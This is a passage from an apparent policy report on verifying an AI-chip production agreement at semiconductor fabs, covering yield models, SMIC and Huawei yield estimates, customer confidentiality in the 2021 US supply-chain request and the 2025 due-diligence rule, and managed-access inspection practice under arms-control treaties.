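A recipe could still help check a fab's declaration, because someone who knew how long each wafer spent in each machine could calculate how many wafers the fab could process. But the fab's purchases of blank wafers also limit its output, and disclosing them would reveal far less.

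Verification is harder if an agreement controls a process instead of a type of chip. US export rules already do this for logic chips, covering processes at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or those that make transistors that are not flat. A fab may use largely the same machines for controlled and uncontrolled processes. SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, by printing the finest layers several times on older equipment. A list of a fab's machines would therefore not show which process a given wafer went through. That depends on the recipe, meaning the sequence of steps and the machine settings. Names such as "7 nanometre" are little help, because they are commercial labels that no longer match the size of any particular feature.

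An inspector could examine the chips instead of the recipe. An electron microscope can show whether a transistor is flat and how closely the features sit. If an agreement defined controlled processes by such measurements, the inspector would not need the recipe's settings. A dead die usually has the same structure as a working one, so the inspector could take rejects and the foundry would lose nothing it could sell. Suppose 1 percent of the wafers that a fab declares as uncontrolled came from a controlled process. A random sample of 300 wafers, with one die from each, would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

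This works only if the inspector can sample from all finished wafers, including scrap. It also exposes the structure of chips that are not yet on sale, which may itself be secret, and it cannot classify a wafer whose transistors are unfinished. Near the threshold, two processes may look so alike that the parties would want more information, such as how many times each wafer passed through a lithography machine. A foundry could reasonably object to disclosing that number, but it is only one of the many thousands in the recipe.

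## Yield

Yield is harder to keep secret than a process recipe when a fab's chips are counted, because it is part of the calculation. A fab that declares how many finished wafers, dies per wafer and good dies it has produced also reveals its yield.

### Where a fab loses chips

Engineers measure losses separately at each stage. Wafer yield is the share of wafers that complete the process without breaking or being misprocessed. Die yield, called simply "yield" so far, is the share of dies on a finished wafer that work. Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly.

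*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a model of chip costs, multiplies these three figures by the pass rate of the final test to get the overall yield of a chip with a single die. Simple multiplication fails for packages with several dies because the manufacturing flow is more complex. For example, one bad connection can waste several good dies. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, splits assembly yield into the success of each bond, the alignment of each die and, for the finest connections, the absence of dust. If one bond in a million fails, the chance that all 100,000 bonds in a package hold is only about 90 percent.

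Die yield depends largely on defects, such as a particle that breaks a circuit. Suppose defects land on the wafer at random and independently of each other, and any one of them ruins the die it hits. The chance that a die escapes is then:

yield = e^(−die area × defect density)

An AI processor die of 8 square centimetres is close to the maximum size, which the research group Epoch AI puts at about 8.5. About 64 such dies fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, slightly more than the round figure of 60 used earlier, so a fab that finishes 10,000 wafers a month makes about 640,000 dies, good and bad. With 0.10 defects per square centimetre, the average die has 0.8 defects and the yield is about 45 percent, so the fab gets about 288,000 good dies a month. With 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 67 percent and the fab gets about 429,000.

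The example is invented, but its defect densities are plausible. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025), a paper on chip layout, cites 0.09 defects per square centimetre for a 7-nanometre process.

Better models drop the assumption that defects are independent. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* explains that the simple formula is far too pessimistic for large chips because faults tend to cluster. When several defects hit the same die, they ruin only one die between them, and more of the others survive. The usual correction is the negative binomial model:

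yield = (1 + die area × defect density / α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and as α becomes very large, the model approaches the simple formula. The layout paper uses an α of 10 for its 7-nanometre example. The table shows the results of both models for the 640,000 dies.

| Defects per cm² | Simple model | Mild clustering (α = 10) | Strong clustering (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67%, 429,000 good dies | 68%, 432,000 | 69%, 444,000 |
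| 0.10 | 45%, 288,000 good dies | 46%, 296,000 | 51%, 327,000 |

Spare circuits matter more to a yield estimate than the choice of model. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) shows how to calculate yield for a die with redundant parts that still works when some of them are broken. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia enables at most 132, so it can sell many dies with a few faulty blocks. If 45 percent of dies were free of defects and Nvidia could sell half of the rest, the share fit for sale would rise to about 72 percent with no change in the manufacturing process.

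### What a declaration gives away

Suppose a treaty asks the fab for two numbers, and it declares 10,000 finished wafers and 288,000 good dies. Neither looks like a trade secret. But anyone who buys the processor can open it and measure the die, which gives about 64 dies per wafer and a yield of 45 percent. Running the simple formula backwards then gives the defect density:

defect density = −ln(0.45) / 8 ≈ 0.10 per square centimetre

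An outsider who assumed strong clustering would get 0.12 instead, so uncertainty about the model gives the foundry little protection. Spare circuits give it more, because if the fab declared that 72 percent of dies were fit for sale, the simple formula would give a defect density of 0.04, less than half the true figure.

Defect density is the more sensitive number because it describes the whole process, not just one product. At 0.10 defects per square centimetre, a 1-square-centimetre phone chip made on the same process should have a yield of about 90 percent. A declaration about AI chips could therefore expose the foundry's performance on chips that the treaty doesn't cover. The estimate would be rough, since some designs tolerate defects better than others.

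Epoch AI has published a calculation of this kind for a phone processor by the Chinese company Huawei. It assumed a yield of 70 percent for the 137-square-millimetre die and found that the same defect density would give 12 percent for an 800-square-millimetre die. If the defects were strongly clustered, the yield for the larger die would be 22 percent, so the choice of model matters much more when extrapolating from a small die to a large one.

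Keeping the wafer count secret would help hide the yield, but outsiders can estimate the count. A rival who knew it to within 10 percent could still work out from the declared 288,000 good dies that the yield was between 41 and 50 percent. Some clues are public. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. That figure is only a weak clue to its AI chip production, because it covers the whole company, including older processes.

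### Who would use the number

A customer could use a foundry's yield to bargain over price. *Floorplet* (2023), a method for planning multi-die chips, estimates manufacturing cost from the yield and the price of a processed wafer. If a wafer costs $20,000, each good die in the example costs about $700 at the lower yield and $470 at the higher one. Customers who buy whole wafers and test them already know the yield of their own products. They would learn more from another customer's yield, which might show that the foundry was giving someone else better results. If a foundry charges per good die, knowing the yield also helps a customer estimate the foundry's profit margin.

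A rival foundry could track the defect density over time to see how quickly a new process was improving, and decide when to launch its own or how low to price it. But the rival could not learn from the number how to remove defects. The number also loses value as the process matures, and TSMC itself shows customers how defect density is falling on its new processes. A leaked yield would therefore probably do less lasting damage than a leaked recipe, although no court case allows a direct comparison.

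Investors already trade on guesses about yield. In October 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its price target for SMIC's shares, partly because it expected profit margins to improve as yields rose, according to *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025). The bank later cut its forecasts of SMIC's revenue from Huawei's AI chips by more than half for each year from 2025 to 2027. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, attributes the cut to low yields. An inspector who knew a foundry's true yield could profit by trading shares, so an inspectorate would need rules against insider trading as well as leaks.

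Governments also want yield figures. In June 2026, the US House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that calls for the yield of advanced AI logic chips at each facility and an assessment that might compare it with yields at Chinese and non-Chinese firms. American officials would use such figures to judge what export controls have achieved, so SMIC's yield is unusually sensitive.

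### SMIC's yield as evidence about sanctions

Export controls deny SMIC extreme-ultraviolet machines. Without them, it needs extra passes to print the finest layers, and each extra pass can spoil the wafer. The controls can also lower yield by disrupting maintenance. Shilov, in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, reported in 2024 that foreign toolmakers were reluctant to service advanced machines in China for fear of sanctions, and that this led to more breakdowns and defective chips.

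Outsiders can measure some results of the controls by buying a phone, but yield is not one of them. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process and found 113 million transistors per square millimetre. A comparable TSMC process has slightly fewer, at 108 million, but SMIC needed more complicated patterning. A working chip does not show how many others failed, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and models to estimate yield.

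Estimates of the yield of Huawei's Ascend AI processors differ. Wccftech reported that the Financial Times put the yield of the Ascend 910C at close to 40 percent in February 2025, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Tsai and Li add in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that the improvement made the production line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. According to Wccftech, the bank Mizuho estimated SMIC's yield at about 30 percent in 2025. Morgan Stanley also used 30 percent for the older 910B, rising to 70 percent by 2027.

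Some of this disagreement may come from loose definitions. The 910C contains two 910B dies, and the reports do not make clear whether its 40 percent yield refers to dies or finished packages. If Huawei paired dies without testing them first and 40 percent of the pairs worked, about 63 percent of the individual dies would be good. Die size causes similar confusion. The research firm SemiAnalysis once described the yields of SMIC's 7-nanometre process as good, in an article largely about phone chips. The firm's later article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called them poor, partly because large dies are hard to make. Both descriptions could be accurate, since phone chips use smaller dies.

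Reports from 2026 show the same dependence on die size. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged SMIC's newest process good enough for phones but expected low yields to make it unviable for large data-centre chips. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while its new Ascend 950 uses two of about 400, probably to improve yield. At the defect density implied by Epoch's phone example, that change would raise the yield of each die from about 18 to 35 percent.

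Estimates of SMIC's wafer volumes are just as uncertain. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Morgan Stanley estimated such capacity at 22,000 for 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, put China's current output of relatively advanced chips below 20,000 wafers. These figures do not all cover the same companies, and they mix capacity with output, but they differ too much for anyone to calculate a reliable yield from them.

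Estimates of Huawei's finished processors in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Mizuho estimated more than 700,000, and Patel and colleagues 805,000. Even an exact count would not establish SMIC's yield. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and they expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit how many dies it could use.

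American policymakers have used these uncertain numbers. When the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China, it reportedly considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, or even at all, without foreign fabs. McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's weak output was evidence that the export controls were working and should stay.

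SMIC and the Chinese government might want to hide SMIC's yield whether it was high or low. A low yield would support keeping US export controls. A high one could persuade Washington either to drop the controls as useless or to tighten them, and Beijing could not be sure which. This is an inference from the American debate, and SMIC has not stated it as its position.

Knowing SMIC's true yield would not be enough to measure the effect of sanctions, because new processes usually start with low yields and large dies lower them further. An analyst would need to compare SMIC's defect density with that of an unrestricted foundry at a similar stage, and even then some of the gap could reflect differences in experience.

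### Counting chips without revealing the yield

A verifier needs the yield only where nobody can count good dies directly. Without such a count, the fab in the example could claim 0.10 defects per square centimetre when it has 0.05, declare 288,000 good dies and divert another 141,000 a month. At least four methods can catch or limit such cheating without asking for the yield, but they differ greatly in how well they keep it secret.

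**Counting every die, including scrap,** accounts for all 640,000, but whoever does the counting learns the yield, since it is the good dies divided by the total. The count also doesn't show whether the rejects are really dead. In the example, the fab would have to hide its 141,000 working dies among 352,000 rejects. About 40 percent of the rejects would then work, so testing ten at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one good die. If only 1 percent of the rejects worked, the fab could still divert about 3,500 dies a month, and the inspector would need about 300 tests, as in the earlier wafer sample, for a 95 percent chance of catching it.

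Such tests require the customer's test program, which may be secret. The agreement would also have to say whether a die with some broken blocks counts as an AI chip. An inspector could avoid both problems by watching the fab destroy every reject, but a designer might then lose partly working dies it had hoped to sell.

**One option is to count only what leaves the site.** Baker's proposal to monitor a fab's exits fits this approach. But if wafers leave the fab whole, counting them at the exit would show only that the fab had shipped at most 640,000 good dies. Counting finished processors as they leave the packaging plant is more useful, and it partly hides the die yield. Suppose each processor needs two dies and 80 percent of packages work, the rate Epoch AI assumes for Huawei. The 288,000 good dies then become about 115,000 processors. Someone who also knew the number of wafers could work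 out that 36 percent of all dies ended up in working processors, but not how many failed in the fab and how many in packaging. If they thought the packaging yield was between 70 and 95 percent, they could narrow the die yield only to between 38 and 51 percent.

This method does not detect dies that remain inside the facility, so a fab or packager could stockpile working dies, record them as scrap and ship them after the agreement collapsed. Inspectors would also have to be sure they were watching every exit.

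A fab could declare a range, such as 250,000 to 300,000 good dies. This would leave the verifier uncertain by up to 50,000 dies, while an outsider who knew the number of wafers could still place the yield between 39 and 47 percent. A wider range would hide the yield better but tell the verifier less about output. Ranges work better when the treaty sets a cap well above the fab's actual output. A statement that the fab made fewer than 400,000 good dies would reveal only that its yield was below about 63 percent. Someone would still have to check that the true number lies within the declared range.

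The verifier could see the yield but tell the other parties only whether the books balance. Cryptographic proofs might one day allow the same check without showing the verifier the entries. The books can balance even when they are false. If the fab records 141,000 working dies as dead, its recorded good dies and rejects still add up to 640,000. The verifier therefore has to test or destroy the actual rejects as well as read the records. The other parties have to trust the verifier's answer, and the yield is no longer secret if the treaty makes the fab publish both how many wafers and how many good dies it makes.

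The strongest check would probably combine a full count of dies, supervised destruction of rejects and a report limited to whether the declaration was correct. The inspectors would learn the yield but would not be supposed to tell their governments. TSMC might accept that risk if the inspectors had no link to a rival or a customer. SMIC would have more reason to object if any of the inspectors were American, because the US government is among those most interested in its yield.

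## Customer identities and designs

A foundry owns its recipes and its yields. Its order book and the layouts it prints also contain its customers' secrets, and a customer whose secret gets out may sue or take its business elsewhere. Four facts are at stake:

- who the customer is, meaning the company that places the order;
- how much it orders, of which product and for what date;
- what the design contains, from the size of the die down to the wiring;
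- who finally uses the chip, which may have changed hands several times by then.

The foundry knows exactly who its customers are and what they order. It holds each design as a file of shapes, but it may not know what the circuit is for, and it often does not know who the final user will be.

A verifier who only counts controlled chips doesn't need most of this information. The foundry can report combined orders without naming customers, and the verifier needs to know only enough about each design to tell whether the chip is controlled. If a treaty tracks chips after they leave the fab, the verifier needs more. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, the verifier would have to learn who receives each shipment.

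### Rivals under one roof

Foundries make chips for companies that compete with each other. Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021) names Qualcomm, MediaTek and AMD among TSMC's major clients. Qualcomm and MediaTek sell rival phone processors, and AMD competes in AI processors with Nvidia, another TSMC customer. Each must send TSMC a complete layout months before the product goes on sale.

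If MediaTek learned that Qualcomm had doubled its order for the spring, it would know roughly when Qualcomm's next processor was coming and how many Qualcomm hoped to sell. It could cut its own prices in advance, or ask TSMC for any discount Qualcomm got for the larger order. The chip's layout would be even more valuable, but mainly before the launch, because rivals can take the chip apart once it is on sale.

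Customers accept this exposure partly because they have few alternatives at the cutting edge and partly because they trust the foundry. TSMC sells no chips under its own name, which gives it an advantage over Samsung, whose processors and phones compete with those of potential customers. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, called customer trust "one of the key elements to our company's success" when explaining why the company would not answer some of the US government's questions (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt*).

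### The 2021 request for information

Those questions are the nearest thing to a test of how foundries respond when a government asks about their customers. A worldwide shortage of chips had idled car factories, and American officials suspected that someone might be hoarding. On 24 September 2021 the Commerce Department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), which gave companies until 8 November to fill in a form. It had 13 questions for chipmakers and their suppliers and another 13 for companies that buy chips. The bureau asked chipmakers for:

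- annual sales from 2019 to 2021, by type of chip, process and expected end use;
- the products with the largest order backlogs, their sales in the past month, and where the company had them fabricated and packaged;
- the top three customers for each of those products, with each customer's share of sales;
- inventories of finished, half-made and incoming products, in days;
- delivery times in 2019 and 2021, for each phase of production;
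- spare capacity, plans to expand, and how the company chose whom to supply when it could not supply everyone.

The form had no questions about yields, process settings or layouts. Companies could mark pages as confidential if they justified it and also filed a public version.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* described all submissions as "entirely voluntary". But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department had other tools if companies did not answer. She meant in particular the Defense Production Act, a Cold War national-security law. Bloomberg reported that she repeated the threat on the day of the deadline. The threat also applied to foreign firms with American operations, because the United States could compel them to answer.

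Opposition was strong in Taiwan. SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021) quotes Fang as saying that TSMC "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data". Taiwan's economics ministry said that chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. An opposition leader asked whether TSMC could stay competitive if it supplied everything Washington wanted, and an individual investor petitioned a court to stop the company giving customers' names to foreign governments. The Taipei Times' *TSMC would not reveal confidential customer information to the US* reports that Kung Ming-hsin, a minister who also sat on TSMC's board, told legislators that confidentiality agreements bound the company.

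South Korea's trade ministry also expressed concern about the scope of the request. *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*, by Kim, Kim and Jung, reports that the ministry then met Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix several times to discuss their replies, and passed their questions to Washington. An industry source quoted by eeNews Analog was worried about competition between chipmakers as well as between their customers. If all the data leaked, the source said, a client could easily choose one chipmaker over another.

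Shen's *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others* describes fears in China that the answers would help Washington target sanctions, although the request did not directly involve any Chinese company. After TSMC replied, Chinese state media called its compliance a surrender. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* reports that Sravan Kundojjala, an industry analyst, saw little threat and thought the submissions looked like standard practice. The fear was still understandable, because the bureau that collected the answers also administers US export controls. Its promise of confidentiality covered publication, but the notice did not expressly rule out other uses within the government.

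### What the companies handed over

TSMC filed three documents on 5 November, two of which were restricted. Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) describes the third, a public questionnaire. In it, TSMC gave revenue for 2019 and 2020 and the share of each type of chip in its production, but left out customer names, inventories and the main bottlenecks. Outsiders do not know what the restricted files contained. TSMC said that it had disclosed no customer-specific information anywhere in the response.

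Samsung marked its whole reply confidential but still omitted its customers and inventories. It cited "contractual obligations" and said it had consulted the Commerce Department. Kim and colleagues note that SK Hynix reportedly gave its inventories by industry, such as computers, instead of by product. This seems to have followed a compromise. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) reports that when companies balked at naming clients, the department agreed to let them group their figures under headings such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile".

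Buyers were sometimes more open. SemiWiki found that Philips, the Dutch medical equipment maker, had publicly reported delaying 13 percent of its production for lack of chips.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, reports more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer. Buyers' median inventory of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021, and their median demand had risen by as much as 17 percent. The main bottleneck was wafer production capacity. The department named the processes where shortages were worst, such as 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250 nanometres for microcontrollers, the small chips that control machines.

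The department did not name any companies in these results. Raimondo said the department "didn't really get what we needed" in a few instances and would pursue those companies one by one, but she declined to say which companies had complied (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). She also said the survey had shown no evidence of hoarding.

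The amount the companies disclosed is encouraging for a verifier. TSMC published production shares by type of chip, which is close to what an output declaration would need, and the Korean firms accepted broad categories. But all three firms refused to name their customers, even in confidence to a friendly government that could have compelled them. The episode also supports premise 5 of the foundries' objection, that a foundry is often not free to consent. Samsung, TSMC's director and Taiwan's economics ministry all cited customers' rights, and a foundry would do the same if inspectors asked for its order book.

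However, diagnosing a shortage is much easier than verifying a declaration. The published medians came from buyers, so the department did not need the foundries' customer lists to calculate them. A median also changes little if a few respondents give wrong answers, whereas a single foundry that under-reports its AI chips can make a count badly wrong. Respondents who were hoarding chips had little reason to say so, and the form gave officials no way to check answers against a fab's records.

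The 2021 request also came from the United States, an ally of Taiwan and South Korea and home to three of TSMC's five largest customers. A foundry would probably be more guarded with inspectors from a rival state. SMIC would have the most to lose, since American officials could use its customer list to choose companies to sanction. The 2021 request cannot confirm this, because it did not give an adversary's officials access to any company's records.

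### The dies that reached Huawei

Even a complete customer list may not show who uses the chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* quotes TSMC's statement in its annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits our visibility" into who uses the final products. TSMC checks that its process can print a customer's layout, then ships the wafers or chips to the customer or a packager, who may resell them.

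TSMC had particular reason to include that warning. In October 2024 the Taipei Times reported that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a TSMC-made die was found in a Huawei Ascend 910B processor. US export controls bar Huawei from buying such dies. Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one in the processor, according to two people familiar with the matter. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and said it had complied with all laws. It was unclear at the time how the die got into the processor.

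Patel and colleagues estimated that 2.9 million dies were involved. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* gives a lower figure. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation.

A verifier with access to TSMC's order book would have seen Sophgo listed as the customer, not Huawei. The customer's identity, the fact foundries guard most closely, would therefore have done little to expose the diversion. It might have prompted questions, such as why a small designer needed so many large dies, but the order volume and die size raise those questions as much as the name does.

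The diversion might not matter for a treaty that only caps production. Each of those dies would count towards TSMC's total whoever bought it, provided the verifier had recognised it as part of an AI processor. A customer that lies about what the chip does is a more serious danger for a production count. TSMC openly made an earlier version of Huawei's Ascend die until September 2020, so it might have noticed a resemblance, but only if it had been free to compare the layouts and they were similar enough.

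### The American due-diligence rule

The US government responded with a rule that makes foundries report on some of their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 16 January 2025, applies when a foundry or packager wants to export a logic chip made on an advanced process, broadly 16 or 14 nanometres and below. The company must presume the chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless it has specific evidence to the contrary.

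A designer that the bureau trusts can supply that evidence by attesting to the chip's performance. If the foundry packages the chip itself outside China and certain other countries, it can instead attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can do the same. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

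The bureau chose transistor counts because foundries often cannot judge a chip's performance. Their contracts may forbid them to analyse a customer's design file, and the file is hard to interpret in any case. A foundry can make a rough estimate without opening it:

estimated transistors = die area × transistors per unit area for the process

At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a phone processor of 100 square millimetres has an estimated 10 billion transistors, so it passes the 30 billion limit. A die of 300 square millimetres reaches the limit. The estimate may be well above the true number, so for borderline cases the foundry may run standard software on the layout file to count the transistors. When a package contains several dies, the company adds up their counts.

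This test would probably have flagged the Sophgo order. The Ascend die measures about 665 square millimetres, so it exceeds the limit at any density above 45 million transistors per square millimetre, and 7-nanometre-class processes typically reach about twice that density. Sophgo could not itself have vouched for the chip, because it is a Chinese company. An earlier warning sign, from 2023, covered chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but a foundry that ships unpackaged wafers does not see the memory. These are inferences, since the rule came after the shipments.

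A verifier could use the same two facts, process and die area, to sort most of a fab's products without reading any circuits. Some large but uncontrolled chips would need a closer look, though.

The reporting duty goes further than the 2021 request. Each quarter, the foundry must give the bureau the names, addresses and contact people of "authorized designers" of controlled AI chips, their completed vetting forms, and the names, model numbers and quantities of the products it sold. Authorized designers are companies based in Taiwan or certain other countries, with no parent in China, that have agreed to supply the information. A designer that refuses cannot vouch for its own chips. The bureau avoids the contractual problem that Samsung cited because the customer itself agrees to the disclosure.

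Foundries do not have to file these reports for approved designers, which the bureau has vetted and named. The original list had 33 companies, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. The exemption makes sense when the reports are meant to catch shell companies, but a production count that left out Nvidia would miss a large share of the world's AI chips.

The rule is still in force in December 2026. Authorized designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status in order to keep vouching for their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that deadline to 31 December 2026. Companies that apply will then remain authorized for only 180 days while the bureau considers their applications. A member of the House of Representatives has called on the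 government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

The rule shows that a government can get customer names and quantities from a foundry when it controls something the foundry needs, in this case permission to export. The rule is less useful for an international agreement, because the reports go to one government, which uses them for export control, and China would be unlikely to let that government verify SMIC's customers.

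### Would a code hide the customer?

A foundry could replace its customers' names with codes. The verifier would see, for example, that customer 17 had received 150,000 dies of product 3, and could follow the product from the fab to the packager without learning who had designed it. In its public reply to the 2021 request, the German chipmaker Infineon proposed a related idea, a platform where companies would share information about demand anonymously.

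Codes fail most obviously for the largest customers. Apple accounted for a quarter of TSMC's sales in 2021, according to SupplyChainBrain, so anyone who saw a coded customer with that share would have known it was Apple.

Smaller customers are also easy to identify if each entry describes the product. Suppose a foundry has made 40 kinds of AI processor in three years, all now on sale, and a coded register lists each one's die area, launch quarter and sales volume. A rival can measure the dies, and the launch dates are public. For simplicity, assume that die areas are spread evenly between 300 and 850 square millimetres, launches are spread evenly over the 12 quarters, and the three features are independent of one another. The table shows how many of the other 39 products would match a given entry on average, and how often none would.

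| What the entry shows | Other products that match, on average | Chance of no other match |
|---|---|---|
| Die area to within 1 mm² either way | 0.14 | 87% |
| Die area in a band 50 mm² wide | 3.5 | 2% |
| The same band and the launch quarter | 0.3 | 74% |
| Band, quarter and one of three equally common volume classes | 0.1 | 91% |

A rival can usually identify a product, and therefore the customer, from a precise die area. Giving a range instead hides the product fairly well, unless the register also gives the launch quarter. A rival that can estimate volumes from the designers' published revenue can then use the volume to identify many of the remaining products.

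Real products are less evenly spread, which can make them harder to identify, because many AI processors have dies close to the maximum size. If ten of the 40 fell in the band from 800 to 850 square millimetres, an entry giving that band and the launch quarter would be unique only about 46 percent of the time. A designer with an unusual die would not have this protection.

Using the same code for all of a customer's products makes the problem worse. Suppose a rival works out from an old processor that customer 17 is AMD. If the register then shows customer 17 starting production of a much larger die, the rival learns about a product AMD has not announced. The foundry should therefore give each product its own code, with nothing linking it to the customer's other products. The verifier can still count the dies, because the fab and the packager can use the same product code for the same dies.

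Replacing customers' names with codes mainly protects them from people who read the inspectors' reports, since inspectors who handle the dies can measure them. Leaving out die areas and launch dates as well would protect customers better than coding their names alone. The verifier could use die areas to classify the products without including the areas in anything it sends to governments. Even then, a code would conceal little at SMIC, because outsiders already attribute much of its AI chip production to one customer, Huawei.

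## Managed access: limiting what inspectors see

Managed access limits what inspectors see, since product codes do not keep a foundry's secrets from those who handle the dies. The host may hide anything unrelated to the question the inspectors came to settle, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer that question another way.

### The bargain in treaty law

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets states take whatever measures they think necessary to protect confidentiality, provided they still demonstrate compliance. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, which also hosts the annex, describes it as binding in the same way as the main articles. The host can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Inspectors must consider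 its proposals for protecting them and work as unintrusively as the job allows. Their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

The most detailed rules cover challenge inspections, in which one state demands an inspection in another because it suspects a violation. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the host to allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitution's limits on searches and its national security. It may not use these exceptions to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must try to settle the inspectors' concern by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the entrance.

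No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its managed-access rules for such inspections are largely untested outside exercises. But inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to commercial chemical plants, where hosts use many of the same techniques.

Nuclear inspections also use managed access, but with a stronger duty to answer inspectors. The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access to more places than its basic inspection agreements do. Article 7 of the model text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons. But the arrangements must not stop the agency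 from doing what it needs to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

A state hosting chemical inspectors must therefore make an effort to satisfy them, but a state hosting nuclear inspectors must leave them able to reach a conclusion. The protocol is more lenient about some places without nuclear material, such as factories that make parts for uranium centrifuges. If a state cannot give access there, Article 5 requires it to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency "through other means". A foundry would probably prefer Article 5, while a suspicious rival government would prefer the stricter rule in Article 7.

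The US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains that the United States reserved a right to refuse inspectors access when it accepted the Additional Protocol. Under this National Security Exclusion, the US government alone decides which activities have direct national security significance, and it can keep inspectors away from them entirely. It can instead choose managed access, for example where civil nuclear work takes place beside secret work. States without nuclear weapons have no such exclusion. If an AI agreement contained a similar one, governments would be tempted to use it for their most advanced fabs, which are the ones a verifier most needs to see.

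Managed access and a guided tour may both follow an agreed route, but on a tour the host chooses what visitors see and does not have to explain the rest. Under managed access, inspectors can pick a room or box the host did not expect, and the host must account for anything it keeps covered.

### What hosts do in practice

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* makes American chemical plants responsible for identifying their own secrets before inspectors arrive, and the government treats information as confidential only if the plant has identified it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written by a research office of the US Congress, advised plants to work out which aspect of a machine was secret: its size, its shape or its presence at the plant. The right protection depends on the answer, since covering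 a machine's dial with a cloth does not hide the machine's size.

The visit opens with a briefing of up to three hours, in which plant representatives describe the site's layout and activities and suggest how inspectors could check the plant's declaration. Inspectors then draw up a plan, and the host can propose changes. In the United States, a team of federal officials accompanies the inspectors, and its leader judges whether the inspectors' requests are reasonable.

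Hosts may cover sensitive equipment with shrouds, boxes or screens, as in military inspections. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, a schedule to a British statute of 1991, gives the inspected state a right to "shroud individual sensitive items of equipment". The Office of Technology Assessment warned that covering a control panel could interfere with production, and that companies might spend too much on shrouds when a piece of tape over a gauge would do. The American handbook suggests that a plant can sometimes "hide in place", which means leaving a machine uncovered and planning the route and presentation so that nobody pays attention to it.

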